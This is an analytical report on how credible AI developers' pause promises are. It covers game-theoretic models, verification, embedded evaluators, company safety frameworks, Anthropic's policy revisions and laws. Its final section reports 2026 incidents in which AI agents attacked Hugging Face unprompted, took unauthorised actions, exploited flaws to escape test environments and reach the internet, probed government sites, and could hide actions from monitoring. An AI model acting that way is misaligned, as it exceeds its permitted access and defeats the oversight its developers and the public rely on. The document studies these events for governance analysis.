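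Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race easier to survive. With these values, restarting can't be worthwhile until the risk from a race falls below 70 per cent. In Gan's scenario, the threat to restart becomes credible after 6.1 months, and the pause can hold until month 10.4 at the baseline monitoring cost. It can't hold longer because growing computing power keeps shortening the time to react. In Gan's payoff formulas, safer technology also makes a breakout more tempting and a race less frightening, so countries gain less by cooperating.

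The more dangerous a leader thinks a race would be, the easier it is for rivals to believe that it will hold back, but the harder it is for them to believe that it would restart if one of them cheated.

| Change to Gan's main example | Months in which the pause can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 0 to 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 0 to 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 0 to 10.9 |
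| Computing power doubles every three months | 0 to 10.9 |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | Never |
| The leader would win 55% of control in a race | 0 to 10.8 |
| The countries verify that both do the same safety research | 0 to 25.5 |
| A race has an 80% chance of catastrophe | 6.1 to 10.4 |
| A race has a 28% chance of catastrophe | 0 to 0.1 |

Gan presents these dates as illustrations and says that no evidence guides some of the values behind them. The model leaves out false alarms and the possibility that inspections could expose military secrets. It also treats being overtaken during the pause as a decisive loss. In the main calibration, a follower that cheated throughout a 36-month pause would overtake the leader, but the leader would still be the first to reach AI that surpasses top human experts, in month 39.6. If only reaching that level first mattered,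 the follower's breakout wouldn't be decisive. The finding that the time to react shrinks is more robust than any of the dates, because it held in every variation that gave the countries some time to begin with.

### Checking chips, data centres and people

Cheaper monitoring lengthens the pause more than any other change in the table, and researchers have proposed several ways to provide it. Gan uses the model to test Plan A, a proposal from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Under Plan A, the United States and China would pause from 2035 to 2040. Each would declare its computing power, inspectors would count chips and audit data centres, and all training runs would take place in audited facilities. Counting chips can confirm a declaration about a known site, and an audit could show what the chips there are doing, but neither would find a hidden data centre.

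*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, concludes that states could verify many kinds of AI agreement without speculative advances in technology. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Mauricio Baker and co-authors, describes six largely independent layers of verification for AI work that uses thousands of advanced chips. One layer is security features built into the chips, which could help confirm what a chip has been used for. Two use separate monitoring devices attached to the chips, so a rival wouldn't have to trust the chip's own records. The other three rely on people, for example through whistleblower programmes, and might reveal a secret site or a plan to deceive inspectors. Baker and co-authors caution that many of the technologies have yet to be built or thoroughly tested. Inspectors could start interviewing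 staff long before those technologies are ready.

Several imperfect layers of verification can work well together. If each of the six layers missed half of all breaches, independently of the others, only one breach in 64 would escape all six. But three of the layers depend on access to the chips, so they would all miss a hidden data centre, and the other three would miss one such breach in eight.

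A developer acting alone could volunteer for such checks, but a foreign government would have little reason to trust monitoring devices supplied by the developer or its home country. It would want to inspect the devices or help build them, which requires an agreement.

### Evaluators inside the companies

A company can admit outside evaluators without waiting for an agreement between states. In September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic alone to giving evaluators access like an employee's, in the same essay that called for slower development. *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026) described the access as permanent. The Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* reported that the evaluators would get offices, badges and company laptops, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company would do the same.

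Anthropic had started to carry out its commitment by 15 October, when *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) announced that a team from METR was getting employee-like access. A Reuters report published by NDTV, *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, gives the terms. Six METR employees have roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessment teams, but they can't see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto their findings on risks, incidents and practices. It can require narrow redactions, which METR may publicly question without revealing what they cover.

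Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs approval to publish. Accenture's work was also at an early stage.

OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named four assessors:

| Assessor | Task at OpenAI | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert their developers' control, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
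| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower scope than METR had proposed |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; no public results on models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | Analysing models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some findings published |

ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying that assessors can see some of the resources its researchers use, including source code and training data. But a critic quoted in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) said that some assessors can speak only to employees OpenAI has approved in advance, and that none can read the staff's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that the industry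 has no standards for such work yet, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors.

thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the projects but concludes that they fall well short of Altman's pledge. The newsletter points out that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. For a rival deciding whether to rely on a promise, that is the most important omission.

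OpenAI and Anthropic both choose their own evaluators. In many cases OpenAI can also approve each member of a team, according to *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) in Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly and already runs a joint business group with it. Anthropic was also discussing pilots with non-profits that would use their own money. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the laboratories they assess, a standard that Accenture doesn't seem to meet.

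OpenAI's outside evaluators have gained broader rights to publish since the summer. METR and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, tested OpenAI's monitoring system in July and August. They gave OpenAI a 61-page report but agreed to publish only a broad summary, and they couldn't disclose what OpenAI had redacted, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that the November terms let Apollo publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, but Apollo can say when OpenAI has declined to confirm something.

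### What a rival could learn from them

A clean report from an evaluator is weak evidence that a promise is being kept unless the evaluator would probably have found a breach and been free to report it. Suppose a rival thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that a developer has broken its promise. If the evaluator would find and report 80 per cent of breaches, a clean report lowers that chance to 8 per cent. If the evaluator's scope is so narrow that it would report only 10 per cent of breaches, the chance falls only to 28 per cent. A rival therefore has good reason to read the part of a report that explains what the evaluator could not check.

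METR's position at Anthropic probably comes closest to the first case. Its staff might well notice if Anthropic started a training run it had promised to delay, although their main task is to assess risks. A competitor would learn less than METR does. The competitor would most like to know how far Anthropic's unreleased models have advanced, but Anthropic lists information about computing power and training as too commercially sensitive to publish. METR could still report whether Anthropic had kept a particular promise without revealing those details. It would have to do so quickly, since a rival that learned of a breach six months later might have lost most of its time to respond.

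A foreign state has further reasons for doubt. The evaluators are mostly American organisations chosen by an American company, and the evaluators can't see what other companies or the government are doing. Chinese officials might also suspect that Washington could order both the company and its evaluators to keep quiet. Those officials would have more reason to believe a critical report than a clean one, because METR would risk its access by publishing criticism.

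Anthropic and OpenAI could also end these arrangements, since both are voluntary. If either expelled its evaluators, rivals would probably hear of it quickly and could treat it as a warning. Mynavi News reports that Amodei now wants a law requiring embedded evaluators, as well as audits by a government agency or by auditors it approves. Domestic competitors would then have less reason to suspect that a company had picked a lenient evaluator, but a foreign state might find an auditor approved by the American government even harder to trust.

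## How pledges are worded, amended and withdrawn

An evaluator can check a company's conduct only against the words of its promise, and some promises leave very little to check. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wrote that he thinks developers can build AI safely, but that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". This promise depends on what Anthropic's leaders believe, so nobody outside the company could tell when it required them to stop. Amodei also didn't say what Anthropic would stop or for how long.

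To be useful to rivals, a pledge must specify a trigger, who decides when a system has reached it, and what the company will then do. Rivals also have to read the escape clause, the rules for amending the pledge, and any penalty for breaking it. An exact threshold binds a company very little if its own chief executive decides whether a system has crossed it, or if its board can change the threshold the week before a system reaches it.

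### Five companies' frameworks

The table compares Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) with four frameworks from 2025: OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (version 2, April), Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 2, February), Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* (February) and xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (August). Companies revise these documents often, so the comparison holds only for these versions.

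| Company | Trigger | Who decides | Promised action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A model that could replace its research staff, or a doubling of the pace of AI progress | The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer, with board approval in some cases | Delay, but only if Anthropic is clearly ahead or its competitors are careful |
| OpenAI | "High" or "Critical" ability in biology and chemistry, hacking, or AI self-improvement | Company leaders, advised by an internal safety group and overseen by a board committee | Safeguards before release at High, and during development at Critical |
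| Google DeepMind | A model that reaches a "critical capability level" | An internal governance body | General release only after that body accepts the safety case |
| Meta | A model that would significantly help with, or uniquely enable, a catastrophic attack | Senior leaders | No release at high risk, and no further development at critical risk |
| xAI | Scores on named tests, such as answering fewer than 1 in 20 forbidden requests | xAI | Release only within those limits |

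All five companies judge their own compliance and can rewrite their pledges. None of them promises to pay anything if it breaks its pledge, so any penalty has to come from staff, customers, courts or the press.

Several frameworks also let a company do less if its rivals are less careful. OpenAI may lower its safeguards if a competitor releases a comparably dangerous system without similar safeguards. It must first confirm that this has happened, judge that lowering them won't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and announce the change. Its safeguards must still be more protective than the competitor's. Google DeepMind warns that its adoption of its own protocols may depend on whether others adopt similar ones. Less obviously, Meta's critical threshold covers only a model that would "uniquely" enable an attack, so if a rival released an equally dangerous model, Meta's own model could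 fall below the threshold without any change to the text.

Such clauses turn a unilateral pledge into a conditional one. This can work well between two developers, as it did for the copying player in the Hold and Release game. With more developers, the least careful one can free all the others from their promises. If a company has four competitors, and each has a 20 per cent chance of releasing a dangerous system without safeguards in a given year, the chance that at least one will is 59 per cent. A rival should therefore expect a pledge with this kind of clause to lapse fairly soon, even if the company that made it is sincere.

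### What Anthropic promised in 2023

The first version of Anthropic's policy, from September 2023, required stricter safeguards for models with certain capabilities, such as the ability to help people make biological weapons. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi quotes the central sentence, in which Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to build models outpaced its ability to follow the safety procedures for them.

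From the start, Anthropic had reserved the right to revise the policy. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, also traces the history of the policy's escape clause. In 2023, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as when a reckless actor was about to cause a global catastrophe. In October 2024, it extended the clause to ordinary competition. It could now lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection, provided it acknowledged the overall danger and pressed the American government to act.

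Other revisions were smaller. The 2024 version extended the interval between rounds of tests from three months to six, after Anthropic had finished one round three days late. Anthropic (2026) says it lengthened the interval to avoid rushed, poorer tests. In May 2025, the month its next security standard took effect, Anthropic stopped requiring that standard to protect against sophisticated insiders. It argued that few employees could steal a model and that the main danger came from large numbers of users. Yet Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), which made this change, still described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards.

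Some of Anthropic's staff described the promise more firmly than the amendment clause justified. When a critic complained that the policy didn't make clear when Anthropic would pause, the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger replied that the conditions were very clear and appeared in large bold type on the second page. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, says employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound them to the mast, as Ulysses was bound so that he couldn't follow the Sirens' song. In Schelling's terms, that would be an irreversible sacrifice of freedom, but the text allowed the company to change the policy. Hubinger has since said he meant only that the policy stated where the lines were, not that they would never move.

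### The withdrawal of February 2026

On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, hadn't reached its AI R&D-4 threshold, the ability to do all the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. It added that ruling this out with confidence was getting harder. Crossing the threshold would have required Anthropic to prepare a detailed case that it had dealt with the danger of models pursuing goals of their own.

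Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect two weeks later. It removed that threshold and the duty attached to it, kept only a much higher threshold for AI research, and dropped the promise to pause. Existing safeguards stayed, but Anthropic moved its more demanding future standards into a list of industry-wide recommendations that it doesn't promise to follow alone.

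Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons in its announcement:

- The thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests couldn't show that the risk was high either.
- Governments had turned towards competitiveness and growth, and were slow to act on safety.
- The strictest safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve. RAND had judged security against the most capable states "currently not possible".

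Anthropic also argues in the policy itself that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting, adds that the old promise gave the company a reason not to recognise danger, because declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could mean years of delay. In an invented example, outsiders think a model is 50 per cent likely to have crossed a threshold. If declaring a crossing has no consequences and the company declares nine crossings in ten, outsiders who hear no declaration can infer a 9 per cent chance that the model has crossed. If a declaration would force a long pause and the company therefore declares only three in ten, that chance is 41 per cent. So a softer promise can make a company's statements about risk more informative.

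Version 3.0 is meant to use this effect by requiring a public report on risk every three to six months. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) has about 60 pages on the danger of models with harmful goals, including a section on ways its argument could be wrong. Anthropic still writes these reports itself and decides what to redact, although the policy requires outside review in some cases.

Karnofsky also doubts that a lone pause would persuade anyone. He expects that in the current political climate it would make Anthropic look alarmist and help its competitors raise money and recruit. He thinks some companies close behind the leaders would see a pause as an opportunity, and he doesn't think the prisoner's dilemma describes their situation. In that game, both players prefer mutual restraint to a race. No promise of restraint, firm or conditional, will persuade any rival that would rather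 race even when everyone else is willing to stop.

### When Anthropic still promises to delay

An appendix to the current policy lists three situations in which Anthropic will respond to its competitors' position or precautions. The first two apply only to "highly capable" models, meaning those that reach Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research. Anthropic will consider the threshold crossed if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI appears to be doubling the pace of progress.

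| What Anthropic must find | What it then promises |
|---|---|
| It has such a model, or soon will, and there is clear evidence that no competitor soon will | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| There is strong evidence that all competitors with such models, or close to having them, can make that argument | To delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs |
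| There is strong evidence that a competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

Anthropic's promise to wait when it has a clear lead closely resembles what the leader does in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where it slows down until its rival catches up. A rival can believe the promise for the same reason, since Anthropic gives up little by waiting while nobody is near. But Anthropic has to be very sure of its lead before the promise applies. If it watches three competitors and takes "clear evidence" to mean 95 per cent certainty, it must put each one's chance of catching up soon below about 2 per cent.

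The promise to match careful competitors has a different weakness. If two developers each promise to be careful once there is strong evidence that the other is, they keep their word whether both are careful or both race. Oesterheld's program avoided this by occasionally holding regardless of its opponent. Anthropic's nearest equivalent is its stated intention to show competitors what it is doing about safety, which might give one of them a reason to start being careful.

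Williams and Freund point out that the rewrite also reversed the default. Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards and could weaken them if competitors were careless, whereas it now starts from weaker ones and strengthens them if competitors are careful or far behind. This matters most when the evidence is unclear. Suppose Anthropic faced 100 dangerous situations, with clear evidence of a careless competitor in 30, clear evidence of careful competitors or a comfortable lead in 20, and no clear evidence in the other 50. The old wording would have required strong safeguards in at least 70 of them, while the new wording requires them in only 20.

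Anthropic has amended the policy four times since February. In April, it stated explicitly that it remains free to pause even when the policy doesn't require it. It used that freedom in November, when it paused the general release of new advanced models, as Scripps News reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Another April amendment tightened the policy by giving the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outside trustees that helps choose Anthropic's directors, the power to demand external reviews and approve the reviewers.

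The July amendment narrowed the threshold for AI research. Anthropic will not treat the threshold as crossed if AI tools are greatly speeding up research but other factors are slowing it down, leaving the overall pace steady. Anthropic says the threshold is meant to identify the start of runaway self-improvement. According to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, which relays a TechCrunch report, Anthropic warned prospective investors that it might reach the threshold soon. It also admitted that it hadn't always noticed accelerations promptly, and said it was considering another update to the policy to keep humans in control of development. That update could make the promise stricter, but rivals can't yet know which version will be in force when the threshold is crossed.

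### Did Anthropic break its promise?

thezvi argues that it did. People relied on the policy when they decided whether to work for Anthropic or support it, and Anthropic did little to correct their belief that it was binding. thezvi compares this with an earlier impression, also spread by some employees, that Anthropic would not push forward the frontier of AI capabilities. But thezvi also thanks the company for announcing the change in advance, and notes that almost nobody thinks it should pause merely because it once said it would. Habryka likewise thinks the old policy was unworkable and that Anthropic was right to abandon it, but says that those who break promises should be held accountable.

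Karnofsky replies that he always expected a new kind of policy to change fundamentally, though he wishes the original hadn't given such a strong impression of a unilateral commitment. Williams and Freund began with a rather negative view and became more positive. They say Anthropic could have kept the promise and fallen behind, kept it and later used the escape clause, or dropped it openly. They prefer the third option because relying on the escape clause would have tempted Anthropic to understate how much risk it was adding.

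In the reputation models, a player breaks a promise by releasing when it had promised to hold. Anthropic withdrew its promise before declaring that any model required a pause, as the text had always allowed. But rivals and employees act on what they expect a company to do, and Anthropic's staff had led some of them to expect more than the text guaranteed. These people saw the withdrawal as a breach of an understanding, so they have reason to discount what staff say about the next policy.

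The rewrite was also evidence about whether Anthropic was committed or opportunistic, but how much it should change an observer's mind depends on what they believed before. Suppose a committed company has a 20 per cent chance of rewriting a pledge like this one because it finds the design faulty, and an opportunist has a 60 per cent chance. Someone who thought Anthropic was 50 per cent likely to be committed should lower that estimate to 25 per cent, and someone who started at 10 per cent should lower it to about 4 per cent. The reactions fit this pattern. Williams and Freund say they were less worried than others partly because they had already thought a pause unlikely. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had called the policy empty, said he would feel betrayed if he had ever believed in it.

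Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode listed the new policy and Anthropic's huge spending on computing power among his reasons for doubting the company, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Amodei replied by citing decisions that had cost Anthropic money, such as delaying its Mythos model and refusing to sell to companies based in China. thezvi accepts that these decisions were costly, but thinks other considerations forced several of them. Under Spence's condition, they are evidence of commitment only if an opportunist would have found them too expensive.

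Announcing a withdrawal early also protects rivals who have relied on the promise, because they can change course before the promiser gets ahead. Anthropic gave such warning in February, but its rules don't require it. The board approves amendments after consulting the trust, and the company must publish the new text no later than the day it takes effect. A competitor that needed three months to restart its own work could therefore lose three months. Anthropic could prevent this by promising three months' notice of any amendment that loosened its duties, except in emergencies.

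### Whether a weaker promise can be more believable

Defenders of the new policy argue that a strict promise is worth little if everyone expects the company to drop it. Suppose a company promises to pause whenever its system is dangerous, and rivals think there is a 10 per cent chance that it would. If it instead promises to pause only while it has a clear lead, rivals think it is 80 per cent likely to keep that promise. By those estimates, the weaker promise makes a pause more likely if the company would have a clear lead in more than one in eight dangerous situations.

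This comparison can miss effects of the strict promise that Williams and Freund identify. The promise made releasing a dangerous model more damaging to Anthropic's reputation, and keeping it would have shown the world that the company considered the danger serious. They think a report in which the company admits to unacceptable risk but justifies a release won't cause the same alarm. Even a promise with a 10 per cent chance of being kept may have done some good if Anthropic would have had only a 2 per cent chance of acting the same way without it.

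It is also harder for rivals to tell when a company has broken a flexible promise. Suppose they think a company is 50 per cent likely to be committed, and it goes ahead with a dangerous system. If it had promised to pause in every case, they would know that it was an opportunist. If it had promised to pause only when it had a clear lead, and rivals put the chance of that at 25 per cent, they would expect even a committed company to go ahead 75 per cent of the time. Their estimate would therefore fall only to 43 per cent. An escape clause that protects an honest company from unfair suspicion also protects an opportunist.

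Anthropic hopes that public goals will supply some of the pressure that its old promise did. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records how it met one of them. The company aimed to build an internal system at least as good at finding ways past its weapons safeguards as all the participants in its public bug bounty competitions combined. It finished in October 2026, almost three months early. This is a real achievement, but it is weak evidence that Anthropic would pause, because the company chose a goal it thought it could reach, compared the results itself, and would have benefited from the system even if it had promised nothing.

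A flexible promise is more useful to rivals when they can check its conditions themselves. For example, a company could promise to withhold a system until a comparable product went on sale, or for a year if none did. Rivals couldn't check a condition that depended on whether the company's leaders believed it had a significant lead.

### How well companies kept the promises of 2023 and 2024

In 2023, leading AI companies began making eight voluntary commitments to the White House, covering matters such as testing, security and research into social risks. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) used a detailed scoring guide to rate what 16 companies had disclosed about their conduct. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, while the average was a little over half. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, the files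 that contain a trained model, where the average was 17 per cent and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

These scores measure how much companies disclosed as well as what they did. A company with excellent but secret protection would score zero, even though some secrecy about security is sensible. But rivals, like the researchers, can't give a company credit for precautions they have no evidence of. Few of the commitments would have required a company to give up a profitable release, so even a perfect score would reveal little about whether it would give one up to keep a promise.

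At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies, including Anthropic, went further. They promised to publish safety frameworks, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if they couldn't keep its risks below the thresholds they had set. Anthropic's decision to drop its own pause commitment seems to conflict with that promise, although the companies were free to set their own thresholds.

Williams and Freund counted 12 companies with frameworks of this kind by March 2026. In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded 12 frameworks against 65 criteria from risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 per cent. Almost none of the companies specified the capabilities at which they would pause development, which is the part a rival most needs to know. The scores cover the companies' documents, not their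 conduct, and a company might behave better than its framework requires. The criteria were also demanding and came from much older industries. Even so, it is hard to show that a company has broken a promise to pause if it never said when it would pause.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* reports that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Amodei writes that it also advocates steps similar to Anthropic's embedded evaluators. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* describes the accord as voluntary and legally unenforceable, though Trump called it "morally binding".

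Of the tests applied to the company frameworks, the Accord does best on the question of who decides, because an auditor could contradict a company's account of itself. The reported measures include no trigger for a pause, and the only penalty is embarrassment. Because the companies promised together, none had to fear being the only one to promise. In Myerson's account, an authority can lead players in a stag hunt to expect better of one another, and a president can act as that kind of authority. But the president led the companies to expect better controls, and a company could meet that expectation while developing at full speed.

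Calvin's list of complaints includes Anthropic's remark after the Accord that "you can't do safety from second place". Competitors who take the remark literally should expect Anthropic to slow down only while it is ahead, which is also what Anthropic promises in its policy.

### What legal force would add

Several laws, including California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, now require developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risk. Under SB 53, a large developer must also follow its framework, and may not make materially false or misleading statements about whether it does. If it significantly changes the framework, it has 30 days to publish the new text and its reasons. California's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation.

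A company subject to this law can still weaken its promise, but only openly. Secretly breaking the promise becomes illegal, and the attorney general and the courts, not just the company, can decide whether that happened. This gives rivals some protection against the breaches they are least able to detect. The fine would hardly matter to a company that stood to gain $20 billion from a release, since it is only 1/20,000 of that amount. An investigation that exposed the breach to customers and investors could cost the company far more.

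Making promises enforceable also gives companies a reason to promise less. Anthropic addresses its legal duties in a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, and keeps its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary. It says it wants the policy to focus on the most catastrophic risks rather than expand to cover every legal obligation. Calvin calls the compliance document weaker and objects that it has no binding provisions on how Anthropic uses its models internally. A rival should therefore check which of a company's documents a court could enforce before relying on them.

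A law could avoid this problem by setting the content of the promise. Amodei's proposals for federal legislation include speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and rules to pace development at the frontier. Calvin is wary of an earlier draft bill that Anthropic shared with Congress. He says it would have overridden significant parts of state law and made it extremely hard for the federal government to block a dangerous system. thezvi considered that draft stronger than a competing bill in some ways and weaker in others, and not clearly better than passing no bill.

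If Congress wrote a duty to pause into law, a company's board could no longer amend it. The company would resemble Schelling's executive who is bound by a legislature, and the same rule would bind its domestic competitors. A foreign government would still have to consider whether Congress might repeal the law or the president might decline to enforce it, but repeal would at least require a public vote in Congress.

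## What the pauses of 2026 told rivals

Between August and November 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each disclosed that they had stopped some work or held back a model. Their rivals could now judge them by some of their actions as well as by their written policies.

### What the companies held back

The first pauses followed an accident in July, when a swarm of AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked to. OpenAI then paused some of its reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model practises tasks and earns rewards for success. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, attributed the pause to the attack and to early evidence that the company's next model, Astra, might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability. Axios' *OpenAI slows release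 of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) had already reported that OpenAI's framework required the company to slow work on Astra until it had the right safeguards.

The August pause lasted two weeks and covered models that OpenAI meant to release, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. The company held back its largest planned run for longer. It restarted that run on 28 August, while some smaller experimental runs were still on hold, according to its *Path to Astra*.

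Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that Anthropic had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents. In one of them, its Mythos 5 model took unauthorised actions. Anthropic said in a post of 31 August, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that it had also halted external tests of its models' hacking skills.

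Companies also withheld finished or nearly finished products. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* reported on 1 September that only a small group of testers would get Astra's full hacking abilities. Later that month, Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* said OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised tasks. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said Meta had delayed one of its Muse models over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*.

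| Made public in 2026 | What stopped | For how long | Stated cost | Who confirmed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 August | OpenAI: some work on Astra | Until stricter controls were in place | No figure | OpenAI and a White House official |
| 18 August | OpenAI: reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Two weeks; the largest run waited until 28 August | "Great cost", no figure | OpenAI |
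| 31 August | Anthropic: some training and external hacking tests | Several weeks for the training | No figure | Anthropic |
| 1 September | OpenAI: general access to Astra's full hacking abilities | Open-ended | No figure | OpenAI |
| 15 September | Meta: release of a Muse model | Not stated | No figure | Zuckerberg |
| 25 September | OpenAI: training, testing and tool use by its most capable models | 11 days, to 1 October | A competitive cost, no figure | OpenAI |
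| 28 September | OpenAI: October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Not stated | No figure | A Wall Street Journal report |
| 30 November | Anthropic: start of pretraining for its next model | At least six weeks | Six weeks in a close race | Anthropic |
| 30 November | Anthropic: general release of new frontier models | Until it is better at flagging misuse | No figure | Anthropic |

None of these companies said how much its restraint cost. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that outside experts estimated the cost of the computing power OpenAI used to investigate the Hugging Face attack at $4 million to $15 million. That estimate doesn't cover the pause itself, which could have cost much more or much less. OpenAI kept working on customer products and other research during the pause, so it lost less than two weeks of progress.

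Lost time may be a better measure than money. Amodei called Anthropic's six-week delay "very substantial", because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks would use up almost half of a three-month lead, and OpenAI's 11 days would use up an eighth.

The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI as saying that it resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October. It had paused this work in September after a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of their test environments, and the agents found previously unknown software flaws that let them reach the internet. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes moving this work into offline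 environments.

But OpenAI published that account only on 23 October. It had announced the pause by 25 September, so rivals knew about it for roughly the last six of its 11 days. After it ended, they had no public notice of that for three weeks. A competitor that had paused in response would have been holding back alone for most of October without knowing it. In Fudenberg and Koh's models, a pause can lead a rival to pause too only if each side can see what the other is doing, and here outsiders learned of both the start and the end late.

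There was also little outside confirmation. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research had found a flaw that would have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

### How much a pause should change a rival's estimate

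Suppose a rival starts with a 0.3 probability that a developer is committed, and thinks a committed developer would pause in a given situation with probability 0.9. If an uncommitted one would pause with probability *u*, then Bayes' rule gives the rival's belief after seeing a pause:

0.3 × 0.9 / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × *u*)

When *u* is 0.1, the belief rises to 0.79. But an accident, a regulator or the threat of a lawsuit might have made even an uncommitted developer pause. If these raise *u* to 0.6, the same pause lifts the belief only to 0.39. So the rival mainly has to work out why an uncommitted developer might also have paused. The table applies this to each case, starting from a belief of 0.3. The values of *u* are guesses.

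| Case | Why an opportunist might have done the same | *u* | Belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's August pause | Its agents had attacked another company, and it had to repair its test environments | 0.6 | 0.39 |
| Anthropic's August pause | Its own models had taken unauthorised actions | 0.6 | 0.39 |
| Limits on Astra | Customers' attacks could bring lawsuits, and OpenAI could still sell the rest of the model | 0.7 | 0.36 |
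| Meta's delayed model | Companies often delay products for ordinary reasons | 0.7 | 0.36 |
| OpenAI's September pause | A model had got out while the company was already under investigation | 0.8 | 0.33 |
| Shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra | A model that exceeds its instructions is a faulty product | 0.5 | 0.44 |
| Anthropic's November delay | Better security protects its own secrets, and restraint helps its case for a law | 0.3 | 0.56 |

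The August slowdown of Astra deserves a little more credit than its timing suggests. OpenAI had found only that it couldn't rule out Astra being at the Critical level, and a company looking for an excuse to proceed could have read uncertain tests the other way. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) described it as possibly the first public case of a leading laboratory slowing a model specifically because of its hacking abilities. But calling a model dangerously good at hacking also advertises its capabilities.

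OpenAI's September pause covered more of its work than its August pause, but the company was under more pressure by then. A Senate inquiry into the Hugging Face attack had begun earlier in September. The Associated Press's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* linked the pause to the discovery that OpenAI's agents had been probing American government websites. Almost any company in that position would want the public to see it stop.

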